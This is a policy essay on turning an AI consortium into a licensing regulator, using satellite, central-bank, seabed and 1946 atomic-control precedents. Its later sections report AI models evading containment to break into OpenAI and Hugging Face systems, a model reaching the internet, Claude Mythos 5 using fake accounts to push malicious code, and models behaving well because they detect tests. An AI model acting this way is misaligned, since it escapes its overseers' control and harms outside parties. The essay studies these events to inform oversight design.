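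The consortium probably could not copy the AEC's 100-day timetable. By 1975 the AEC's regulators had been licensing reactors for about twenty years and had been a separate group for nearly fourteen, so they already had a chief, procedures and a caseload. A consortium that had only built models would have none of these, and would need to set up its licensing department several years before it split.

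The states should also be careful about assets they forget to mention in the treaty. The 1974 Act gave nearly all unmentioned assets to the developer, which made sense when most of the AEC's work was weapons and research. In AI, such assets might include an unpublished test for dangerous abilities or the notes from an abandoned training run. The treaty could let the regulator copy these before the developer took them.

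## When an operator gives up its business: satellites, central banks and the seabed

When Congress divided the AEC, the US government kept both halves. The member states of two satellite organisations, Intelsat and Inmarsat, instead handed the operating half to private companies. In each case they left behind a small treaty body to make sure the company kept its promises to the public. The two bodies have supervised their former businesses for about 25 years, with very different results.

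### Intelsat and the supervisor that ran out of money

Intelsat, from which MacAskill took his two-stage treaty, had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It then faced competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. According to Forethought, developed countries stopped supporting it for two reasons. First, competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. Second, the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to win over poor countries with satellite links.

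On 18 July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites and customer contracts to a private company, also called Intelsat. The treaty body, which now has 149 member states, became known as ITSO. As ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) explains, the company received the assets and the right to use the members' orbital positions and radio frequencies. In return, it promised to maintain global coverage, serve "lifeline" countries that depended on it, and give customers access without discrimination. A contract called the Public Services Agreement sets out these duties and also requires the company to report to ITSO and fund it.

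Francis Lyall, a space lawyer, doubted early on that the arrangement would last. In *The Protection of the Public Interest in the Light of the Commercialisation*, Lyall (2004) pointed out that two thirds of the members voting could end the treaty after twelve years, and he expected commercial interests to press for this. He also worried that the company now answered to US regulators. The members voted in 2012 to continue the treaty, and ITSO's trouble came from the contract instead.

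The contract guaranteed funding for the first twelve years. After that, ITSO's director general had to negotiate funding with the company's chief executive, which led to two three-year deals. In 2019 Intelsat refused to pay, and ITSO drew on its savings while it took the company to arbitration. The arbitrators ordered Intelsat to pay $101,000 in March 2020, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat upsets ITSO with non-payment*. Intelsat then filed for bankruptcy, which suspended the case.

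Intelsat told the bankruptcy court that ITSO had only narrow supervisory functions, had padded its budget with unnecessary costs and had built up more than $800,000 in reserves, as reported in Advanced Television's *Intelsat rejects ITSO claim* (2020). One of the three promises also covered much less than it once had. Intelsat said that the last lifeline contracts had expired in 2019, according to a document from the FCC, the US communications regulator. With less to supervise, ITSO could perhaps have managed on less money, but the company it supervised should not have been the one to decide how much less.

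The dispute left ITSO almost unable to work. In the year to June 2025 it received $850,000 from Intelsat and spent $1,010,251, including $698,970 on staff, according to ITSO's *External Auditors Report FY 2025* (2025). It ended the year with $20,626 in its operating account. A separate fund for legal disputes with Intelsat, which had started with $500,000, held $15. Intelsat had to refill this fund only after formal arbitration had begun, so ITSO would have had to start a case before it had the money to pay for it.

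Intelsat had also stopped sending some of the information it had agreed to provide, so ITSO could not tell whether the company had fully met its obligations in 2025. ITSO's one serious threat, in principle, was the loss of frequencies. Since 2017 the treaty has allowed other operators to take over frequencies that the company no longer uses, if they accept the same duties. But the United States and the United Kingdom license those frequencies, so ITSO would need their help to carry out the threat.

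ITSO's situation improved after SES, a larger satellite company, bought Intelsat in July 2025. SES agreed to fund ITSO until the end of fiscal year 2028, and ITSO describes the relationship as far more cooperative. But ITSO still depends on the company's goodwill. The contract can change only if both sides agree, and ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026) acknowledges that SES has no strong reason even to consider an amendment. The director general therefore advised members to let the new relationship develop before proposing any. That may be sensible diplomacy, but a regulator with secure powers would not have to wait until its licensee was willing to cooperate. The agenda for ITSO's assembly in autumn 2026 still included a legal analysis of whether a company could reject the whole agreement under US bankruptcy law.

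### Inmarsat and the distress signal

Inmarsat began in 1979 as an intergovernmental organisation providing satellite communications to ships. Its members later faced commercial pressure to privatise it. According to the law firm WilmerHale, some parties wanted to privatise it completely, while many governments, particularly in developing countries, insisted on keeping the service that carries distress calls. In 1999 the members turned the business into a company and kept a treaty body, IMSO, to oversee the distress service.

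IMSO started with better legal tools than ITSO. Lyall notes that it could enforce its agreement in British courts. It also held a special share in the company that let it block changes to the public-service duties or a voluntary winding-up. At first the company's other shareholders were mostly parties to the treaty. Lyall expected them to think the same way in both roles, and he saw this overlap as protecting the distress service. In a body that licensed competitors, the same overlap would create the equity conflict described earlier.

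More importantly, the company needs official recognition. An international convention on safety at sea requires many ships to carry equipment for the distress system, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, decides which satellite services qualify. IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), which replaced the 1999 contract with Inmarsat, sets out what happens if the service falls short. IMSO first tries to settle the problem informally, then sends a warning letter, and then a formal letter of non-compliance that sets a deadline. If the company misses it, IMSO must immediately advise the shipping agency whether to keep, suspend or withdraw recognition, and the agency's decision is final. If a dispute goes to arbitration, the company pays the costs, including IMSO's reasonable legal fees.

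IMSO's funding is also safer. Under IMSO's *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026), its template for all satellite providers, the member states approve the budget and divide the cost among the providers by a formula. The providers can raise concerns, but the budget doesn't need their approval.

IMSO is tiny too, so money alone does not explain the difference between the two bodies. IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026) reports revenue of £1.4 million for 2025, about a third of it from a separate job auditing a ship-tracking system. Staff cost £1.1 million, and about two thirds of that went to three senior managers.

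Two failures in 2023 tested IMSO's supervision of Inmarsat. In April a satellite fault cut off distress services in most of the Pacific region for over two hours, and in much of it for more than three hours after that. In August another fault stopped them for nearly three and a half hours. Inmarsat still met the yearly standard of 99.9% availability, but it broke the rule that service must be restored within one hour. According to IMSO's *Analysis and assessment of the GMDSS performance of Inmarsat Global Limited* (2024), IMSO sent a letter about the breach, took part in a training exercise it had requested, and inspected a backup ground station in Italy. Inmarsat retrained its operators, revised its procedures and began testing the backup every month.

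During the April failure, Inmarsat told IMSO that safety broadcasts were intermittent. The next day a member state reported that one part of the Pacific was receiving none. IMSO used the company's data and other sources to work out what had happened. Without ships and coastguards to report problems, IMSO would have depended much more on the company's account.

IMSO's compliance procedure does not include fines, so it has few options between a written warning and a recommendation to withdraw recognition. When Inmarsat was the only recognised provider, withdrawal would have left many ships without a satellite distress service, so the threat was hardly credible. It became more credible when a second operator, Iridium, came under IMSO's oversight. Iridium signed its agreement in April 2019, as Marine Link reported.

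When Iridium arrived, IMSO began judging its former business's competitors as well. Denmark had proposed this wider role in 2002, and some members had opposed it as unnecessary bureaucracy. The shipping agency has since recognised a Chinese service that uses the BeiDou satellites, but at the end of 2025 IMSO had not issued the service's letter of compliance because of "pending implementation issues". IMSO had used outside experts for the technical assessment and charged the applicant for their work. A small supervisor can therefore delay a newcomer without employing engineers for every question, provided that independent experts exist.

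### Goodhart's argument about central banks

IMSO had no satellite business by the time it assessed Iridium and BeiDou. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Evolution of Central Banks* (1988) that central banks had needed a similar separation, because a bank could not properly supervise and rescue other banks while it competed with them.

His argument begins with a privileged bank, usually the government's own. Other banks keep their reserves there because it is safe and lets them settle payments with one another easily. In a panic, they turn to it for cash. It should lend to a bank that is sound but temporarily short of money, and usually refuse one whose loans have gone bad. To tell the two apart, it needs confidential information about their business. It also has to monitor banks in normal times, because those that expect a rescue may take more risks.

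A central bank that competes with other banks is badly placed to support them. It gains customers when a rival fails, so it may be slow to help. Its rivals know this and will hide what they can from it. Even an honest refusal to help looks suspicious. Goodhart concluded that modern central banking emerged only when early central banks stopped trying to maximise profits and withdrew from competition.

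The Bank of England was his main example. It opened in 1694 as a private company that lent to the government, and also took deposits and lent to merchants. An Act of 1844 put the issue of banknotes in a separate department and left the banking department free to behave much like any other bank. The banking department competed hard for business in the next few years, and critics blamed it for feeding the boom that ended in the crisis of 1847. So separating the departments did not remove the conflict, and may have made it worse for a while.

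In May 1866 the Bank refused to save Overend, Gurney & Co., a large London firm that dealt in short-term commercial debt. Contemporaries understandably suspected revenge, because the two had quarrelled for years. In 1858 the Bank had stopped lending routinely to such firms, and in 1860 Overend had tried to force a change of policy by suddenly withdrawing a large sum in banknotes. But the refusal was probably right, since Overend was almost certainly insolvent in 1866 and the Bank lent heavily to others once the panic began.

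By 1890, when Barings nearly failed, the Bank of England was able to persuade other banks to contribute to a joint guarantee. The Bank gave up most of its ordinary commercial business over the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the government nationalised it in 1946.

The Bank lent to the market in 1866 and organised the Barings rescue in 1890, while it still had private shareholders and commercial customers. This is awkward for Goodhart's theory, because the Bank's withdrawal from business may have followed from its public role as much as it made that role possible. A defender could reply that the Bank was already putting profit second by then, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test.

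Economists who favour free banking, such as Lawrence White and George Selgin, argue that the Bank of England became dominant because of legal privileges, not because banking naturally needs a leader. For more than a century, for example, the law prevented other English banks with more than six partners from issuing notes. Competing banks could also supervise one another. In nineteenth-century New York, the banks' clearing house examined its members and organised emergency credit in panics. Goodhart doubted that such clubs would act fairly when their members' interests clashed. The panic of 1907 gives him some support, since the clearing house did not rescue the Knickerbocker Trust, which was not a member.

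I find the narrower version of his claim more convincing than the historical one.

 A bank can lend in a crisis while it competes, but other banks will trust its decisions less and tell it less.

The Bank of England still had power over other banks after it gave up commercial business, because they needed its emergency lending and held accounts with it. For decades it supervised them largely by persuasion, with no general banking statute until 1979. Its formal authority was less secure. The government moved bank supervision to a new regulator in 1998 and returned it to the Bank in 2013, after the financial crisis.

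### The seabed regulator and its mining company

The International Seabed Authority combines the roles of regulator and operator by design. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. It gave the Authority the power to license and regulate mining, and its own mining arm, the Enterprise. Developing countries wanted the Enterprise because they feared that only rich countries' companies would have the technology to mine.

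The original design heavily favoured the Enterprise. Every company applying for a site had to explore an area large enough for two mines and hand over its data. The Authority would then give one half to the company and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. Applicants were therefore paying for prospecting that could benefit a future competitor owned by their regulator. Member states had to finance the first Enterprise mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees, and contractors had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy the technology elsewhere. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out.

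A second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, brought many of them in by removing most of these advantages. It cancelled the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Enterprise must follow the same rules as other contractors, and its first operations must be joint ventures. The Authority's secretariat carries out the Enterprise's functions until the Authority's council decides that the Enterprise can operate independently. The council must consider that question when it approves another operator's commercial mine or receives a commercially sound proposal for a joint venture.

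The system of reserved areas survived, but its main users so far have been companies and agencies sponsored by developing countries. By the end of its 2025 session, the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining. The Enterprise had an interim head but no mine, and it does not appear to have begun operating independently in 2026. The conflict of interest that worried industrial countries has therefore never been properly tested. Some of that conflict would remain even without the Enterprise, because the Authority is due to collect payments from commercial mines and would gain from approving them.

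A US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, challenged the International Seabed Authority in April 2025 by applying to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and has had its own licensing law since 1980. The Authority maintains that nobody may mine the international seabed without its consent, but it cannot physically stop a company that a powerful non-member protects.

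### Who needed whom

The table compares the four supervisors on whether they had real authority without an operating business.

| Supervisor | Operating business | What companies needed from it | Authority without the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSO | Transferred to a company in 2001 | Very little, since two governments licensed the frequencies | Weak, and nearly lost when the company stopped paying |
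| IMSO | Transferred to a company in 1999 | A letter of compliance, and a good report to the shipping agency | Real, but limited to distress services |
| Bank of England | Given up gradually | Emergency loans and accounts for settling payments | Strong, though the government removed supervision for 15 years |
| Seabed Authority | Never started | A contract to explore or mine | Substantial over members, untested in commercial mining |

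ITSO and IMSO are the most useful pair to compare, because their origins, budgets and contracts were similar. Inmarsat needed a recognition that it could lose, whereas ITSO depended on Intelsat for money and information. Other differences may have contributed. Intelsat went bankrupt, and governments probably care more about safety at sea than about the terms of satellite access. Even so, the heads of ITSO, IMSO and a similar body overseeing the European operator Eutelsat agreed in December 2025 that their organisations differ in how they are funded and how they secure compliance.

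Inmarsat is the most like an AI consortium that closes or sells its laboratory. States created it by treaty to run an expensive technology, it gave up the business, and the remaining body came to assess newcomers as well as its own successor. The seabed regime is closer to a consortium that keeps its laboratory, but the Enterprise has never mined anything, so there is no evidence from it of how such a regulator behaves.

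The comparison with Inmarsat is weakest on what the supervisor has to detect. When a distress service fails, ships notice within hours, and IMSO can compare their reports with the company's. A model with a dangerous ability may work perfectly for its customers, so they may have nothing to report. IMSO also applies fairly stable standards that another agency wrote, whereas a converted regulator would have to write its own and keep changing them. It would need far more technical staff than IMSO can afford.

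Satellite operators and AI developers also differ in what they lose by ignoring the supervisor. A satellite operator without recognition loses part of the maritime market but can still sell other services. An AI developer without a licence could train its model anyway, unless states controlled the chips or enforced a ban. If the consortium gave up its laboratory before states had secured those controls, the regulator would be in ITSO's position, asking companies for information they had little reason to give.

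## Deciding whether the regulator should keep building frontier models

IMSO can supervise satellite companies without owning a satellite, partly because it can hire independent experts. Frontier AI would have few such experts at first, so the member states have to decide whether the converted regulator should keep training models itself, which is the most important choice in the conversion.

The strongest case for building comes from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and four other consultants wrote for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson. They concluded that a treaty against atomic bombs, policed by inspectors, would not give adequate security, and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. Only the authority would be allowed to carry out "intrinsically dangerous" operations.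 It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safe work under licence, such as running small research reactors and some kinds of power station.

The United States presented an amended version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Nobody set up the Authority, so the case for it rests only on reasoning.

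### Four premises from 1946

The consultants gave four main reasons for letting one body both develop nuclear energy and control it:

1. The line between safe and dangerous work keeps moving, and only a body that does the research will see it move.
2. An agency that only inspects cannot get good enough staff.
3. Control works best when the same people plan it together with the technology.
4. Nobody else may do the dangerous work, so any sign of it reveals a violation.

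The best of these reasons is that the line between safe and dangerous activities can move. The consultants wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives mainly so that it would be the first to know if some new material could fuel a bomb. They thought a control agency could not "deserve confidence" unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line. Their own line soon needed correcting. It relied on denaturing, which meant adding something to plutonium or uranium to make it very hard to use in a bomb. They had been too hopeful about denaturing plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

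A developer's assessment of how dangerous a model is can change within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. By 1 September, it was convinced that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

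OpenAI learned this first because the model was its own, but an outsider with the same access could have run the same tests. To learn of each new danger first without relying on a licensee, the regulator would have to train a more capable model than any licensee had, and so would be the first to create that danger.

The worry about staff looks weaker today. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, trains no frontier models, yet its staff do demanding technical work. They have tried to defeat the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, and have investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI. But this is research, and the consultants may still have been right about routine inspection. It is also unclear whether a regulator could pay enough to keep such people.

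The consultants gave practical examples of planning control and development together. The Authority could leave a uranium deposit alone if it would be too hard to audit, or choose a method of separating isotopes because inspectors could follow it easily. In AI, OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). An outsider could hardly add such detectors without the developer's help.

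This is a good reason to think about control early, but a regulator can do that without building models. Under the 1946 plan, anyone who wanted a research reactor would submit the design to the Authority for approval and advice. A licensed power reactor would have no place to insert uranium that it could turn into more bomb material. An AI regulator could likewise require certain detectors as a condition of a licence. The consultants also hoped that engineers visiting a reactor to give advice would notice more than ordinary inspectors. They probably would, though an engineer who has recommended a design may be slow to find fault with it.

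Conversion most weakens the premise that violations are visible. As the consultants pointed out, it is far easier to spot an operation that should not exist than to find out whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. While the consortium has its monopoly, any other data centre training a frontier model is breaking the law, and the chips and electricity it needs make it hard to hide. Once ten companies have licences, a huge data centre is no longer suspicious, and inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. Violations remain easy to spot only when the developer has no licence or the training run is larger than anyone is allowed.

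The licences proposed in 1946 were also much less dangerous than a licence for a frontier model. The Authority would have licensed only work that was physically far removed from a bomb. The consultants thought that someone who diverted the fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can use it as soon as they have enough computers. Lilienthal and his colleagues therefore never argued that a builder should license its rivals to do the dangerous work, which is what a converted regulator would do.

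The Acheson-Lilienthal report accepted some competition in safe work. It expected about half of all atomic electricity to come from the Atomic Development Authority's own plants and half from other people's reactors, which would burn fuel leased from the Authority. The report considered this overlap an advantage because it would keep the Authority's experts in touch with outsiders and discourage "bureaucratic inbreeding". A power company waiting for the Authority to approve its reactor might have objected that its regulator was also its competitor.

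### The case against building

If the regulator's laboratory sold its models, the regulator would have a reason to hold back rivals. Even if the laboratory sold nothing, running it would leave the regulator attached to its own methods and past assurances. The other objections would apply even to a fair regulator.

The regulator's laboratory could speed up the race to more capable models. If the regulator needs a model at least as good as its licensees' models to understand them, every advance by a licensee is a reason to train a larger one. The licensees would then see a publicly funded laboratory catching up or pulling ahead. Even if the laboratory kept its methods secret, they would learn from its success that a new ability was achievable, and they would spend more to develop it themselves.

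A defender of the laboratory could answer that it might slow development, because the regulator could refuse to license any training run larger than those it had already carried out and studied itself. This is probably the best modern version of the 1946 argument. Its weakness is that the licensees would have to wait for a regulator that was also their competitor. They would press it to hurry and suspect it of protecting its lead whenever it paused for safety.

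Another objection is the concentration of power. The consultants thought a complete monopoly on atomic energy would be "hard to live under" and would lose public support. They also wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. Model weights are harder to balance this way, because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

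The regulator would also have inspectors inside every licensee's data centre. If it owned a model with Astra's hacking ability too, whoever controlled the regulator could spy on or disable all the other developers while legally forbidding them to catch up.

But a regulator without its own model could be too weak to protect itself. It would hold every frontier developer's secrets, making it an obvious target, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. The regulator would therefore need a strong model, and renting one from a company it was investigating would be uncomfortable. It could avoid most of this difficulty by running copies of several licensees' models on its own computers, with no connection back to the companies.

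### What it takes to host a frontier model

The remaining objection is that a regulator with its own laboratory would be a second source of the danger it regulates. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how serious this objection is.

During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI ran some models with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

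OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs involving Astra were waiting for safer computers.

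The new rules required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and were meant to stop any single breach from giving a model unauthorised access to the internet. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used by the jobs it watched. The monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

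OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the stricter system that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

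An agent that acted every five seconds could take 720 actions during the hour that the August procedure allowed, but only seven in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start with the order, so the faster procedure helps little if nobody has noticed the problem.

A regulator with its own frontier laboratory would need all of this, including the engineers to maintain it and the willingness to stop its own work for weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) recommends requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as a longer-term aim. Companies could send such documents to the regulator, but the regulator would have to review its own laboratory's documents itself unless the states appointed someone else to do it.

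Giving up training would not remove all the danger, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. During an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator that only tests models therefore still needs strong containment. It could run the riskiest tests in the licensee's own facility, which would at least avoid creating a second copy of the model that could escape or be stolen.

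A simple calculation can help the states decide whether the added danger is worth it. If N licensees and the regulator's laboratory each have the same small chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the laboratory makes the world safer only if the knowledge it gives inspectors reduces the licensees' risk by more than 1/N. That threshold is 25% with four licensees and 5% with twenty, and it halves if the laboratory is half as risky as a licensee.

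The calculation leaves out any effect on the race, which would count against the laboratory. It also suggests that the case for building is weakest at first, when there are few licensees, and improves as more join. This is awkward because the consortium's laboratory will be at its best when the monopoly ends.

### What METR could judge from outside

The case for keeping a laboratory depends heavily on how well an organization can judge frontier models without building them. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best available test of this. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

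The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. It examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

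The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. So a small team with one confidential document could correct the impression given by the public evidence, but it could not establish whether the models were trustworthy.

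METR had much more information for the November assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) singles out one useful item, the date each model became available to most employees. An outsider who watches only public releases can't know that a more capable model is already helping to build its successor.

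METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the difference. In its public August report, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

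METR reached these valuable findings without needing a laboratory. An earlier review also had a practical effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

Readers, however, had to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but another team could not check the reasoning.

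METR could not establish some things even with access to the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers, who had built the models, were also very uncertain about what it meant. This counts against the idea that building models brings understanding of them.

A laboratory of its own would have filled only some of the gaps in METR's work. Making Anthropic publish more would have required legal power. METR neither asked nor was allowed to try the unreleased models, but a licence could require that access. Training experience would have helped more with interpreting the internal measurements, because someone who has watched many training runs knows which oddities are normal.

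Building frontier models would also help the regulator answer questions that require an experiment. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. They considered two explanations, that training had improved and that the newer models detected they were being tested. An experiment could train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with the improved method, and compare how they behave when nothing indicates a test. The regulator would need either its own training computers or the power to order a licensee to run the experiment.

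AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic was giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The next month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, including rules on settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. These arrangements are voluntary so far, and the companies could presumably end them.

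### Five options and their costs

The regulator could work without models, test its licensees' models, train small models for research, train frontier models without selling them, or run a full commercial laboratory.

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so any current figure is an estimate. Outsiders guess that training the largest models of early 2026 took around 10^27 FLOP. A chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second, as in the earlier auditing example, would need about 278 million hours to do that much computation. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, the run would cost about $1.1 billion. This is close to a 2024 projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

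Besides the final run, a frontier laboratory pays for experiments, failed runs and specialist staff. If these bring the total to four times the cost of the final run, which is again an assumption, the laboratory costs about $4.4 billion a year. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the laboratory's total cost grew at that rate for another three years, it would reach about $60 billion a year.

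Testing is much cheaper. The ten tests a year in the earlier example would take 36 million chip-hours, or $144 million. Adding OpenAI's 20% for monitoring would raise this to about $170 million. Training twenty research models with 10^25 FLOP each, a hundredth of the computation for a frontier model, would add about $220 million.

The table leaves out the salaries of inspectors, whom the regulator would need under every option.

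| Option | Knowledge gained | Conflict left | Yearly cost | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No models | Whatever records and interviews reveal | Very little, but much reliance on developers' accounts | Almost nothing beyond inspectors | Another trusted public body does the testing |
| Test licensees' models | What the models can do, including halfway through training | Little, apart from holding companies' secrets | About $170 million | The regulator can compel access and order experiments |
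| Also train small models | How safety methods and warning signs behave during training | Some attachment to its own methods | About $390 million | Results from small models usually hold for large ones |
| Train frontier models but never sell them | Problems that appear only at full scale | No sales to protect, but a reputation and perhaps a lead | About $4.4 billion, rising fast | Full-scale experiments are essential and licensees cannot be made to run them |
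| Full commercial laboratory | The same, plus how customers use and misuse models | All of the conflicts described earlier | More than $4.4 billion, less income from sales | States want a public developer but cannot agree on a separate body to run it |

Working without models is hard to defend for a body that grants licences. METR's October review shows that such a regulator could find flaws in a safety case but would struggle to say whether the model itself was dangerous. Working this way might be acceptable temporarily, for example if the regulator's test computers were not ready when the first applications arrived.

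Testing licensees' models would greatly improve the regulator's oversight at a modest cost. The regulator could look for dangerous abilities itself instead of accepting the licensee's scores, and it could repeat a test when the result looked odd. But it could test only the models that licensees chose to build. If they all used the same flawed safety method, inspectors might find the flaw too late, or learn nothing from the tests about how to fix it.

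Small training runs would partly solve this problem. A run of 10^25 FLOP is small by current standards, but it is ten times the limit above which Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to ban private training in 2023. With models of that size, staff could add a known flaw during training and see which warning signs appeared, or compare two versions of a safety method. They would also keep some sense of how training goes wrong. But as with the AEC's nine-inch reactor core, the results might not hold at full scale, and they could then make inspectors overconfident.

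This doubt is the best reason to train frontier models without selling them. That option is also the closest to the Authority's research on explosives, which the consultants wanted so that the Authority would know where danger began. But it would be cheaper to commission an occasional full-scale experiment from a licensee, much as the NRC can commission work from government laboratories. Each experiment would cost about $1.1 billion, so the regulator could pay for one every year or two for far less than the $4.4 billion. The arrangement would fail if licensees could refuse or delay, or if the question was too dangerous to give to a company.

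If the states keep a laboratory instead of selling it, they could reduce racing by requiring it to stay behind the licensees. For example, it might train nothing larger than the largest licensed model of a year earlier. Licensees would then have little reason to race it. The laboratory would lose the chance to discover a danger first, but it could still investigate what had already gone wrong elsewhere.

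Running a commercial laboratory would add little to the regulator's knowledge. Selling models does show how people misuse them, but licensees could report this. The main attraction is income, which member states might find hard to resist after a few more years of rising costs. They should then compare keeping a commercial laboratory inside the regulator with dividing the consortium, which would also give them a public developer that earned money. The Seabed Authority has its own mining company, but the company is idle, so it provides no evidence about combining regulation with commercial work.

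On present evidence, the regulator should test its licensees' models, train small models for research, and have a firm right to commission larger experiments. Without that right, it would be much easier to justify the regulator building frontier models that it doesn't sell, despite the danger and expense.

Before closing the laboratory, the states could test whether the regulator can find serious flaws in models without it. While the monopoly lasts, they could have the laboratory prepare several models with hidden flaws and give them to two teams of examiners. One team would have the laboratory's full help, and the other would have only the tests, records and small training runs available to a regulator without a frontier laboratory. If the second team missed serious flaws that the first caught, the states would have a reason to keep the laboratory open longer.

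## Keeping expertise once others are building

When the monopoly ends, the regulator's staff will probably understand frontier AI better than most companies applying for licences. They will gradually lose that advantage if the in-house laboratory closes, or even if it only stops leading the field. The loss may be hard to see, because officials can keep issuing licences and publishing standards long after they stop understanding the newest models.

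### Three kinds of expertise

Engineers who have trained models are better able to tell whether a sudden jump in a model's errors comes from a faulty chip, bad data or something that justifies stopping. They learn this by doing the work and write little of it down, so the regulator loses most of that knowledge when they resign.

Skill in testing, however, could survive the closure of the laboratory, provided that licensees have to hand over their models. A tester finds out what a model can do, looks for ways around its safeguards, and judges whether it behaves well only because it has detected a test. This takes constant practice on new models, but the tester need not have trained them.

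The regulator also needs to know what licensees are doing now, such as which models they have trained but not released. This knowledge goes out of date fastest. An engineer who left OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would have known nothing about its August findings on Astra. But it is also the easiest to replace, because the law can make companies disclose it.

A regulator can be strong in one kind of expertise and weak in another. Its testers might show that a model is dangerous while nobody on the staff can judge whether the developer's proposed change to training would fix the problem.

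### How quickly training experience wears away

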